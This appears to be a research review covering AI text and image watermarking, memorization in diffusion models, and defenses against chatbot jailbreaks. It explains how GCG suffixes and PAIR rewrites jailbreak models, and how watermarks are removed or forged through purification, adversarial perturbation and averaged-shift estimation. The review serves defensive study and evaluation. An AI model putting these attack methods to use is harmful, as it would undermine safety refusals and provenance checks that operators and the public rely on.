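A detected watermark is evidence that a company's model was involved in producing a text, but it can't establish who wrote the text. If a person writes an essay in Polish and Claude translates it into English, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the translation carries a full watermark even though all the ideas are the person's.

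Detection is less certain for text that Claude only proofread. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) relays Anthropic's warning that such text may trigger the detector. Anthropic later said that a light correction usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect. The result depends on how much Claude changed and how long the text is, so two students who both asked only for proofreading could get different results.

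The absence of a mark proves even less, because the text may be short or heavily edited, or it may come from another company's model with a different key. OpenAI also warns that a watermark doesn't show whether text is accurate, who owns it or how much a person contributed, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

Most people can't run these detectors. Aaronson complains that Google's restrictions made its watermark of limited use to academics, who had been begging him for a way to catch cheating. He had expected Anthropic to let anyone check a text, but its detector is still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI gives access to approved researchers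 and expert organizations case by case, citing the risk of false positives and missed watermarks. Restricting access also limits the trial-and-error attacks that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had warned about.

### Traces in models trained on marked text

Watermarks can also provide evidence about how another company built its model. Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), working mainly with Maryland-style green lists. In watermarked text, certain words follow others unusually often, and a model trained on that text learns a faint preference for the same combinations.

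To test for this, an investigator who has the key runs text through the suspect model and counts how often its predicted next tokens are green. Each combination of tokens counts only once, as in the corrected test that Fernandez had helped develop for ordinary detection. When investigators could run the model directly, they detected the traces even when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 of such a result by chance.

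The legal duty to mark text makes this test both more useful and harder to interpret. A model secretly trained on Claude's answers may now pick up the watermark, but so may a model trained on web pages that contain those answers. Even a strong trace would therefore show only that a model was trained on marked text, not that anyone copied Claude on purpose. Changing keys from one request to the next should also weaken the traces, because a model trained on the answers would learn conflicting preferences.

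### What the deployed systems owe to Maryland

Google's and Anthropic's algorithms derive from Aaronson's proposal, which predates the Maryland paper by a few months. Aaronson's and Maryland's methods both tie each word choice to the preceding words, but neither company adds Maryland's bonus for green words. OpenAI has released too little about textGrain to trace its origins with confidence.

Maryland's contribution was to publish a watermarking method that other researchers could test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave the complete method, its failure rates and a statistical test, all of which others could criticize and correct, while Aaronson never published a paper on his scheme. Mistral still introduces its watermark by contrasting it with theirs. OpenAI reported separate detection rates for different text lengths and amounts of editing, as the Maryland follow-up had called for, although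 there is no evidence that OpenAI took the idea from there.

Goldstein had expected watermarking to work in practice only if companies cooperated on a standard. The EU has given them a shared duty, but each company still has its own key and detector. A teacher with one suspicious essay would need access to several detectors, and none would recognize text from a model that someone runs at home without a watermark.

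## Do image models copy their training data, and can their output be marked?

Between 2022 and 2024, Goldstein's group measured how often image generators copy pictures from their training data and designed a watermark for generated images. Feizi's and Huang's groups then showed how attackers could remove that watermark and several others. Companies now mark huge numbers of images, but with a different method.

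### From noise to a picture

The generators in these studies are *diffusion models*. During training, the software mixes real images with random Gaussian noise, and a neural network learns to predict the noise in each mixture. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this, typically about 50 times. At each step the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software combines them:

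predicted noise = N(empty) + s × [ N(prompt) − N(empty) ]

The number s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The part in brackets is the *text-conditional noise prediction*, the difference the prompt makes at that step. Changing the starting noise normally gives a different picture for the same prompt. Stable Diffusion, the open model in most of these studies, works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels.

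### Searching for copies

A generative model *memorizes* when it reproduces items from its training data. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (2022), a joint project of Maryland and New York University, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues looked for generated pictures containing an object or background that also appears in a training image, allowing for small differences such as a crop or a color shift. They excluded copies of an artist's style, which are harder to define and which copyright law usually permits.

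To find software for comparing images, the team tested ten image-matching networks on ten datasets, some of which contained deliberate partial copies, such as an object pasted from one photograph into another. For Stable Diffusion, the team relied mainly on SSCD, a network built to detect copies. SSCD turns each image into a list of numbers, and multiplying two lists gives a similarity score. Scores above 0.95 indicate duplicates, and the team saw a lot of copying among pictures that scored above 0.5.

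Models trained on only 300 or 3,000 celebrity photographs copied some of them outright. A model trained on the full set produced lookalikes but no exact copies, and one trained on ImageNet showed no significant copying. Stable Diffusion should have copied even less, since its training set had more than 2 billion images.

The researchers gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from its training data. About 170 of the pictures it produced, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 against some training image. None of the pictures matched the image its caption came from. The model was copying other images, sometimes because of a stock phrase. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced a particular sofa about 20% of the time.

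The true rate for these captions is probably higher than 1.88%. The team had the resources to search only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the part they searched. The matching network must have missed some copies too. However, a few high scores may be false matches, and training captions are more likely than ordinary prompts to trigger copying. The figure is therefore a rough lower bound for training captions and a weaker guide to everyday use.

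### Why models copy, and how to reduce it

In a follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues gave a newer version of Stable Diffusion 100,000 prompts from real users. They compared the resulting pictures with about 400 million training images, and 1.2% of the pictures scored above 0.5. Some of these were false matches between pictures with simple textures. The model, the prompts and the search had all changed, so the drop from 1.88% doesn't show that any one of them reduced copying.

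Duplicates in the training data are a plausible cause of copying. In the first study, the training images with the closest matches appeared an average of 34 times in the part of the data searched, compared with about 12 times for a random image. But the newer version still copied images after its developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

Somepalli and colleagues found that captions also affect copying. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small datasets with different kinds of captions. Models copied least when every image had the same caption and most when each had its own accurate description. Captions made of random words fell in between. The researchers compared a specific caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model's memory. If a duplicated image comes with many different captions, no single caption is strongly tied to it, and in some tests copying fell as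 the number of duplicates rose.

They tried several remedies based on this idea. The table gives the similarity score that only 5% of generated pictures exceeded, so lower numbers mean less copying:

| Training images | No remedy | About 20 captions per image in training | Random words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added duplicates | 0.638 | 0.420 | 0.524 |
| Duplicated images | 0.576 | 0.470 | 0.489 |
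| Duplicated images and captions | 0.663 | 0.470 | 0.555 |

Varied captions worked best but require retraining the model. Random words work with an existing model but can add unwanted things to the picture.

### Catching a copy as it forms

A memorized prompt produces nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise, so the prompt has an unusually strong influence. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this influence by averaging the length of the text-conditional noise prediction across steps. They flagged a prompt if the average was above a threshold, which requires no access to the training images. Wen did the work as an intern at Sony AI, with coauthors there and at Zhejiang University.

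The team tested 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images and 2,000 others that they assumed were safe. An earlier method generates many pictures for one prompt and checks whether they resemble each other:

| Method | Pictures per prompt | AUROC | Memorized prompts caught at 1% false positives | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, first step only | 1 | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 seconds |
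| New method, first ten steps | 1 | 0.989 | 94.4% | 1.9 seconds |
| Earlier method, finished pictures | 16 | 0.934 | 52.3% | 39.6 seconds |

One in five test prompts was memorized, far more than in ordinary use. If only 1% were memorized in practice, the fastest version would correctly flag 760 of every 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag 990. Its flags would then be a poor basis for refusing requests, but the errors would do little harm if the software only adjusted the flagged prompts.

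Wen and colleagues also built a method for making that adjustment, which alters the numerical form of the prompt until the text-conditional noise prediction shrinks. This takes at most six seconds. The same calculation identifies which words cause the copying, which people often guess wrong. The image company Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to prevent copies of a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but users could still get the picture without the word. Developers can also prevent some memorization by skipping training images for which the noise prediction is unusually large, which adds about 10% to training time.

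*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) cites all three Maryland papers and adds a theory of how memorization arises, including a bound on how closely the final picture reproduces the original. Somepalli and colleagues noted in 2023 that several lawsuits were testing whether companies are liable for copies their generators make. A similarity score can help show that a model copied an image, but it can't determine whether the copy was fair use.

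### How Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the noise

Older image watermarks slightly alter a finished picture. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) instead puts the mark in the random noise the model starts from, so it affects the layout of the whole picture. Like the Maryland text watermark, this method doesn't require retraining the model.

The method uses a *Fourier transform*, which describes an array of numbers as a sum of waves. The results form a second array, with the broadest waves at the center and the finest at the edges. If someone rotates a picture, its Fourier transform rotates by the same angle, so a pattern of rings around the center stays the same. The watermark works as follows:

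1. Draw random starting noise and compute its Fourier transform.
2. Replace the values in a small circle at the center with a secret pattern of rings. Each ring has a single value, drawn from a bell curve so that the pattern resembles ordinary noise.
3. Reverse the transform and generate the picture as usual.
4. To test a picture, run the generation process backward to estimate the starting noise.
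5. Compute the Fourier transform of that estimate and compare its center with the secret rings. If the match is much closer than chance would produce, the picture carries the watermark.

The fourth step is possible because the method generates images with DDIM, which adds no randomness after the start. Each generation step changes the picture only a little, so the network's prediction at one step is close to its prediction at the next. The tester doesn't know the original prompt and uses an empty one, which is accurate enough.

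The team tested the method on Stable Diffusion, with 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures in each run. The table gives the AUROC for the ring pattern, for a pattern of random values without rings, and for RivaGAN, an earlier watermark that a trained network adds to finished pictures:

| Edit | Tree-Ring, rings | Tree-Ring, random values | RivaGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
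| Rotation by 75 degrees | 0.935 | 0.486 | 0.173 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| Cropping and rescaling | 0.961 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Added noise | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.888 |

The ring pattern improved detection of rotated images, as expected from the theory, and the watermark barely changed image quality. But the AUROC scores overstate its reliability. Averaged over unedited images and six kinds of edits, the ring version had an AUROC of 0.975 but detected only 69.4% of marked images at a 1% false positive rate.

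*Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reports a replication that matched the original on unedited pictures and came close on blurred ones, with an AUROC of 0.965. On rotated pictures, its AUROC was 0.463, no better than guessing. That is close to the original result for random values, so the replication may not have reproduced the benefit of the rings.

Only someone with the model can run Tree-Ring's test, and the method depends on DDIM. Wen and colleagues also didn't know how many users could have their own distinguishable pattern. According to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), later work found that the number is small. *Hidden in the Noise* also describes how a fixed pattern shifts all marked pictures in a similar way, which lets an attacker with many marked and unmarked pictures estimate the shift from their averages and use it to forge the mark.

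### Feizi's trade-off for faint watermarks

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, showed that noise can also erase watermarks. In *diffusion purification*, an attacker adds Gaussian noise to a picture, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Other researchers had proposed this as a defense against adversarial examples because the noise drowns out small malicious changes, and it drowns out faint watermarks in the same way.

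Feizi's group proved a limit on every detector that faces this attack:

share of marked images missed + false positive rate ≥ 1 − erf( r / (2√2) )

Here erf is the error function, which is related to the bell curve, and r is W/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image. W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance unmarked images would have to move for their distribution to match that of marked ones. The proof resembles the argument behind randomized smoothing. Noise makes two nearby images hard to tell apart, and no later processing can restore the lost information.

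| Ratio r | Smallest possible sum of the two error rates | Most marked images caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 39% |
| 2 | 32% | 69% |
| 4 | 5% | 96% |

The guarantee covers only very faint marks unless the attacker adds a lot of noise. Suppose a watermark shifts every value in a 256-by-256 color image by 1 out of 255, using the same pattern each time. Few people would notice, but W is about 1.7 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. To get r down to 1, the attacker needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.7, which is more than the full range from black to white.

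The attack was more effective in practice than this calculation suggests, probably because real detectors are much worse than the best possible one. On 100 ImageNet photographs and their watermarked versions, purification with a moderate amount of noise cut the detection AUROC for several faint watermarks to below 0.65.

Tree-Ring changes the picture much more, and it withstood purification in these tests. Saberi and colleagues attacked it by training their own classifier to separate marked from unmarked pictures, then making adversarial examples against that classifier. Many of these also fooled the real detector, which the attackers had never queried. Changing each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255 lowered Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14, so the detector usually gave marked pictures lower scores than unmarked ones. StegaStamp, a watermark designed to survive printing and photography, resisted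 the attack until the limit reached 12 out of 255, which can leave visible traces.

The group also tested spoofing, as it had for text. It could get detectors to label a real photograph as AI-generated by blending the photograph with a watermarked image of pure noise.

A second theorem covers detectors that look for signs of AI generation without a watermark. If added noise never changes such a detector's answers, its AUROC can be at most 1/2 + ψ − ψ²/2. This is Feizi's formula for text detectors, with ψ replacing the total variation distance. ψ is an upper limit on how different real and fake images can look after the noise is added, so it falls as the detector tolerates more noise. In tests on real and manipulated faces, detectors that tolerated more noise had lower AUROC scores.

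Saberi and colleagues concluded that a robust image watermark would be hard to design but "not necessarily impossible".

### WAVES: the same attacks for every watermark

Earlier studies were hard to compare because they used different attacks, images and measures of success. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to address this. It came from Huang's group, with Wen and Goldstein among the coauthors. The team ran 26 attacks on Tree-Ring, StegaStamp and Stable Signature, which builds its mark into the generator's decoder. They used three datasets of 5,000 images each and measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also combined eight measures of image quality, because an attack is of little use if it ruins the image.

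The table shows the share of marked images detected, averaged over every strength of each attack:

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Cropping and resizing | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% |
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Blur | 56.3% | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
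| Small changes aimed at the generator's own image encoder | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Small changes aimed at a classifier the attacker trained | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100% |

Tree-Ring did much worse under rotation and cropping than its original AUROC scores suggested, partly because these tests set a strict limit on false positives. That limit also helps explain why Tree-Ring looked vulnerable to noise removal here but not in Saberi and colleagues' tests.

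Each watermark's weakness follows from its design. Tree-Ring's detector compresses the picture with the generator's encoder to find the starting noise, so small changes that distort the encoder's output also hide the mark. Many companies use a publicly available encoder, which lets an attacker prepare such changes. An and colleagues noted that even OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used a public encoder, and they advised against doing so. Stable Signature fails when another model rebuilds the picture, because the new picture never passes through the decoder that adds the mark.

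StegaStamp was the most robust overall. Its developers trained it on pictures with simulated real-world damage, much as adversarial training uses attacked images. However, it can leave visible flaws.

The benchmark also showed that attacks using a classifier trained by the attacker depend heavily on which pictures the attacker has. The version in the table needs unmarked pictures from the same generator, which an attacker can't get if the company marks everything. When the team used ordinary photographs instead, the attack failed completely, apparently because the classifier learned to separate real pictures from generated ones rather than marked pictures from unmarked ones. A third version, which used only marked pictures from two different users, worked about as well against Tree-Ring as the version in the table. None of these attacks could reliably add a Tree-Ring mark to a clean picture.

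*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls WAVES the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind.

### Image watermarks in 2026

The most widely used image watermark is now Google's SynthID, which works differently from Google's text watermark of the same name. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes one network that adds the mark to a finished picture and another that detects it, an approach closer to StegaStamp than to Tree-Ring. According to the paper, the main reason for this choice is that the same system can mark pictures from any generator. The drawback is that the added signal has to be both invisible and quick to apply.

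Google had marked more than 10 billion items with SynthID by May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). By October 2026, Google put the total at over 180 billion (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

Google's competitors have adopted SynthID too. In May, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that its images would carry the watermark, and it added audio in July. Chawake (2026) reports in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* that Apple followed in October with pictures from its Image Playground app and some AI-edited photos. Google now relies more on the hidden mark. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that in August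 the company began letting users remove the visible label while keeping SynthID in place.

Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector, open to everyone since October, that checks images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. This comes closer to the shared standard that Goldstein wanted for text, which people can't yet check across several companies in one place.

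OpenAI also attaches signed metadata under an industry standard called C2PA. OpenAI says the metadata can hold more information about a picture's origin, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Even with both, a negative result proves little, as with text. OpenAI warns that its checking tool can miss a picture if someone has stripped the metadata and damaged the watermark, or if the picture came from an older model.

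Opening the detector to everyone also makes trial-and-error attacks easier, because attackers can check whether each attempt worked. Wen and colleagues had considered it an advantage of Tree-Ring that outsiders couldn't do this. WAVES didn't test SynthID, so its results can't show how well SynthID's watermark would survive such attacks.

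## Can random changes to a prompt stop a jailbreak?

In July 2023, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and two colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a program that jailbreaks chatbots automatically by adding a suffix of about 20 tokens of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacement tokens and tries 512 variations of the suffix at each of 500 steps. Suffixes made with open models often worked on commercial chatbots too.

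In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) showed that these suffixes break easily. GCG jailbroke Vicuna on 98% of harmful requests and Llama 2 on 51%. Randomly changing 5% to 20% of the suffix's characters at least halved those rates in nearly every test, and some kinds of change brought them below 1%. The Penn group based a defense on this weakness, borrowing the idea of noisy copies from randomized smoothing for images.

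### Altered copies and a vote

SmoothLLM needs no access to the model's parameters. For each prompt, the software does the following:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Alter q percent of the characters in each copy at random. A *swap* replaces scattered characters, a *patch* replaces a run of neighboring ones, and an *insertion* adds new characters after randomly chosen ones.
3. Send every copy to the model.
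4. Have a judge decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
5. Take the majority verdict.
6. Return one of the answers that agrees with it.

The changes cover the whole prompt, because the software doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

The last step is in effect a vote among the copies on whether to answer or refuse, so the software may return an answer that its own judge has flagged. In the GCG tests, the judge only checked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted everything else as a jailbreak. It would therefore flag a normal answer to a harmless question too, and blocking every flagged answer would have made the chatbot useless.

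Let α be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. If the copies are independent, the defense succeeds with probability

Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t)

which is the chance of getting at least N/2 heads from N tosses of a biased coin. With α = 0.7 and ten copies, it is about 95%. Ties count for the defense, and without them the figure would be 85%. The vote strengthens whichever side is already ahead. If α is 0.4, ten copies succeed only 37% of the time, which is worse than using one copy, and if α is 0.2 they succeed 3% of the time.

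To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the jailbreak works if fewer than k of the suffix's characters change and fails if k or more do. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and each copy has M altered characters. For swaps,

α = Σ from i = k to min(M, m_S) of [ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M) ] × β(i)

The part in brackets is the probability that exactly i of the altered positions fall in the suffix. β(i) is the probability that at least k of those i characters change, since a random replacement occasionally matches the original. The SmoothLLM preprint mistakenly has C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i), and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* gives the correct form.

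The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 95 of them in the suffix. If k is 8, an attack fails once 8 suffix characters change. At q = 10%, the software alters 16 characters, about 9 of them in the suffix. That makes α about 78%, and using ten copies raises the defense's chance of success to 99%. At q = 5%, the software alters only 8 characters, and all of them would have to land in the suffix for the attack to fail. α then drops below 1%, and the vote reduces the defense's chance of success to almost zero. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on k, which the defender doesn't know.

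### Results against suffix attacks

With swaps and more than six copies, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With only two copies and q = 10%, swaps lowered its success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM also cut the success of two other suffix attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to near zero. RandomSearch changes a suffix at random and keeps the changes that improve it, while AmpleGCG uses a language model trained to write suffixes.

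The headline figures somewhat overstate how well the defense works, because Robey and colleagues tried several values of N and q and plotted the best result for each model. A real defender would have to choose these values before seeing the attack. Large values of q, however, can make the defense look worse than it is. When the changes made a prompt unreadable, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the judge counted that reply as a jailbreak because it contained no phrase of refusal.

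The team also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which the defense's random character changes and vote don't provide. Changing characters can also change the number of tokens, so the gradients from different copies don't line up. The researchers therefore attacked a version of the defense that altered tokens instead of characters, then tested the resulting suffixes on the real defense. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is limited evidence that the defense is secure, because it may only have made gradient-based search harder.

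### What the defense costs

Robey and colleagues described the loss on ordinary tasks as modest. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing would score 50%, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and to 64.3% with swaps, using 20 copies and q = 5%. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, both models scored about 33% without the defense and between 23% and 29% with q = 5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the defense removed most of the models' advantage over chance.

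A proposed variant was meant to avoid this loss by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. But under the rule as printed, the vote finds a jailbreak only if all N altered copies of the prompt produce one. If the model refused even one copy, it would still be given the unaltered attack, so the printed rule can't explain the strong protection the paper reports for this variant.

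The defense queries the model N times for each prompt and then judges the answers. Running ten copies took about four seconds, while GCG took 90 minutes to two hours and about 256,000 queries to make one suffix. Robey and colleagues concluded that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker. However, an attacker can reuse or share a suffix after making it once, while the defender has to run the extra queries for every message.

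### Maryland's simpler defenses

A month before SmoothLLM appeared, Goldstein's group had tested whether standard ideas from image robustness could stop GCG. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) first tested a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in AdvBench, so only the suffix could trigger the filter. It caught nearly every GCG prompt, but it also rejected about 6% of harmless instructions, or 9% when it checked each ten-token stretch separately.

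An attacker who knows about the filter can make GCG search for suffixes that are both fluent and effective, but GCG did this poorly. Once 20% of its suffixes could pass the stricter filter, they worked no better than asking the harmful question directly. Halving the suffix to ten tokens raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the filter from 17% to 32%.

The group then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it:

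| Target model | Attack succeeds, no defense | Attack succeeds, prompt paraphrased | Plain harmful request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing mostly removed the suffix, leaving the model with something close to the plain request. This protects a model that would refuse that request, but not one like Alpaca, which usually answers it. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by 10% to 15%. An attacker with full access to the paraphraser could defeat the defense. The team used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token adversarial prompt exactly.

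*Retokenization* keeps the wording but splits some tokens into smaller ones, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". It reduced GCG's success rate to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco. But it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests on Vicuna from 6% to 11%, apparently because safety training covered only normally split text.

Adversarial training, the main defense for image models, did not stop GCG attacks on language models. Making one GCG suffix can take hours, so the team couldn't generate new attacks during training, as "free" adversarial training had done for images. They trained on harmful prompts written by people instead, and GCG still succeeded on 95% or 96% of requests.

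Jain and colleagues argued that this difference in computation should change the threat model. A limit on the size of a change makes little sense for prompts, because nobody inspects them for small alterations. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, and valuing any defense that greatly increases the computation an attack needs. GCG already needed 100,000 to a million times as much as an attack on an image classifier. They acknowledged that better text optimizers might change this. Attackers soon found a way to do without the optimizer.

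### Attacks in ordinary language

In October 2023, the Penn group published PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a harmful request until another complies, often in fewer than 20 queries. The rewritten request might be set in a story where the crime is legal, or include a claim that the user is a security expert. These prompts are fluent, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. Random typos don't stop them either, because changing a few characters doesn't change a prompt's meaning.

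Robey and colleagues tested this with ten copies and q = 5%. The table gives PAIR's success rate:

| Target model | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

SmoothLLM did better than the filter but left Vicuna and GPT-4 vulnerable. Its measured benefit also depends heavily on the settings. The paper's headline comparison gives a 29-fold reduction for GPT-3.5, compared with about sixfold in this table.

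If character changes rarely defeat an attack, making more copies can't help, since the vote then favors the attacker, so a different kind of change is needed. Ji, Hou and colleagues from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Penn and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab kept the copies and the vote but had a language model rewrite each copy (*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, 2024). Their method, SemanticSmooth, has seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating the prompt into French, summarizing it, paraphrasing it and reformatting it.

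Correcting a prompt's spelling disrupts a nonsense suffix but barely changes a fluent story built around a harmful request, while a summary may drop the story and leave only the request. For a harmless question, a light correction is safer than a summary, which might lose an instruction. The team trained a small network to choose rewrites for each prompt, rewarding it when the model refused an attack or answered a harmless question correctly. The network learned to favor summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts.

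The table shows results on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. AutoDAN is an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to improve jailbreaks written by people. In the adaptive columns, the attacks ran directly against the defended model:

| Defense | Ready-made PAIR prompts that succeed | Adaptive PAIR | Adaptive AutoDAN | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
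| SmoothLLM with swaps | 46% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Maryland's paraphrasing | 36% | 70% | 60% | 29.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 10% | 28% | 60% | 22.9% |
| SemanticSmooth with learned choices | 20% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |

SemanticSmooth kept nearly all of Vicuna's ability to follow instructions, while SmoothLLM lost more than half of it. Erase-and-check, which Feizi's group had designed to stop attacks that add tokens, was better against PAIR but rejected too many harmless prompts. Paraphrasing seemed to work, but once the attacker could adapt to it, PAIR succeeded almost as often as with no defense.

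Still, a third of adaptive PAIR attacks got through SemanticSmooth. The test used only 50 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be 13 percentage points higher or lower. The network that chose the rewrites had also been trained on GCG and PAIR prompts, so neither attack was new to it.

The rewrites also suggest that GCG's nonsense may work because some suffixes carry instructions much like those in jailbreaks written by people. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the results contained a recognizable tactic, most often a request for a particular output format or for computer code. Evaluators then saw paraphrases of two prompts that made the same harmful request with different suffixes, along with the model's answer to one of the original prompts. They matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

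### Does the guarantee hold for real prompts?

SmoothLLM's formula is exact if a suffix is k-unstable, but real suffixes are very unlikely to be. A suffix is k-unstable only if every string of the same length that differs from it in at least k places fails to jailbreak the model. If attackers can find two very different working suffixes of equal length for the same request, neither is k-unstable for a small k.

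A weaker condition would be enough for the proof, since the defense makes only random changes and is very unlikely to stumble on another working suffix. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* therefore lets a share ε of the altered copies succeed even after k suffix characters have changed. For swaps on Llama 2, the measured success rate after k changes roughly followed

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The curve's last term implies that about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. For ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6. In the paper's example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and each copy has 24 altered characters. α is then at least 93%, and a vote among ten copies would fail less than once in 10,000 times.

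That last step is questionable, however, because the curve averages over many suffixes, while the voting formula uses the value of α for a single one. Suppose 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and 5% never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but using more copies wouldn't stop the suffixes that never fail. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure α separately for each suffix.

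*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* avoids k entirely. It proves that any smoothing defense succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

With ten copies, the paper's bound requires α to be at least 0.89 for a 95% guarantee. The paper calls this bound tight, but the exact coin-toss formula requires only about 0.70. A defender can't use either one to predict α for an attack nobody has seen yet.

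Even a correct guarantee covers only one submission of a prompt. The defense makes new random changes each time, so an attacker can keep resubmitting the same prompt, as with any chatbot that refuses most of the time.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

When Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) published *SmoothLLM* in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they removed the abstract's claims that it was the first defense of its kind and the state of the art. They now claim "improved robustness" against the same four attacks. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) likewise changed "state-of-the-art robustness" to "strong robustness" when SemanticSmooth appeared at a conference in December 2025.

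By then, other researchers had shown that a good result against a fixed attack can be weak evidence that a defense works. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* reports that AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines jailbreak strategies, succeeded 64% of the time on unprotected GPT-3.5, 56% with SmoothLLM and 38% with SemanticSmooth. The paper's own defense, which damages each copy of the prompt as SmoothLLM does and then repairs it with one of SemanticSmooth's rewrites, lowered the rate to 31%.

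*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used people, language models and other search methods to break 12 well-known defenses of various kinds. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers that introduced the defenses had reported rates near zero. According to the paper, adaptive testing of language-model defenses is worse than testing of image defenses was a decade earlier. The adaptive tests of SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth used only a few automated attacks from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how either defense would perform against a skilled attacker with more time.

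In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were already circulating in public and were not adapted to the defenses. Without any defense, four models refused every prompt, Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56, for an average success rate of 13.3% across the six models. The average rose to 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with SemanticSmooth. The perplexity detector flagged nothing in 3,000 tests.

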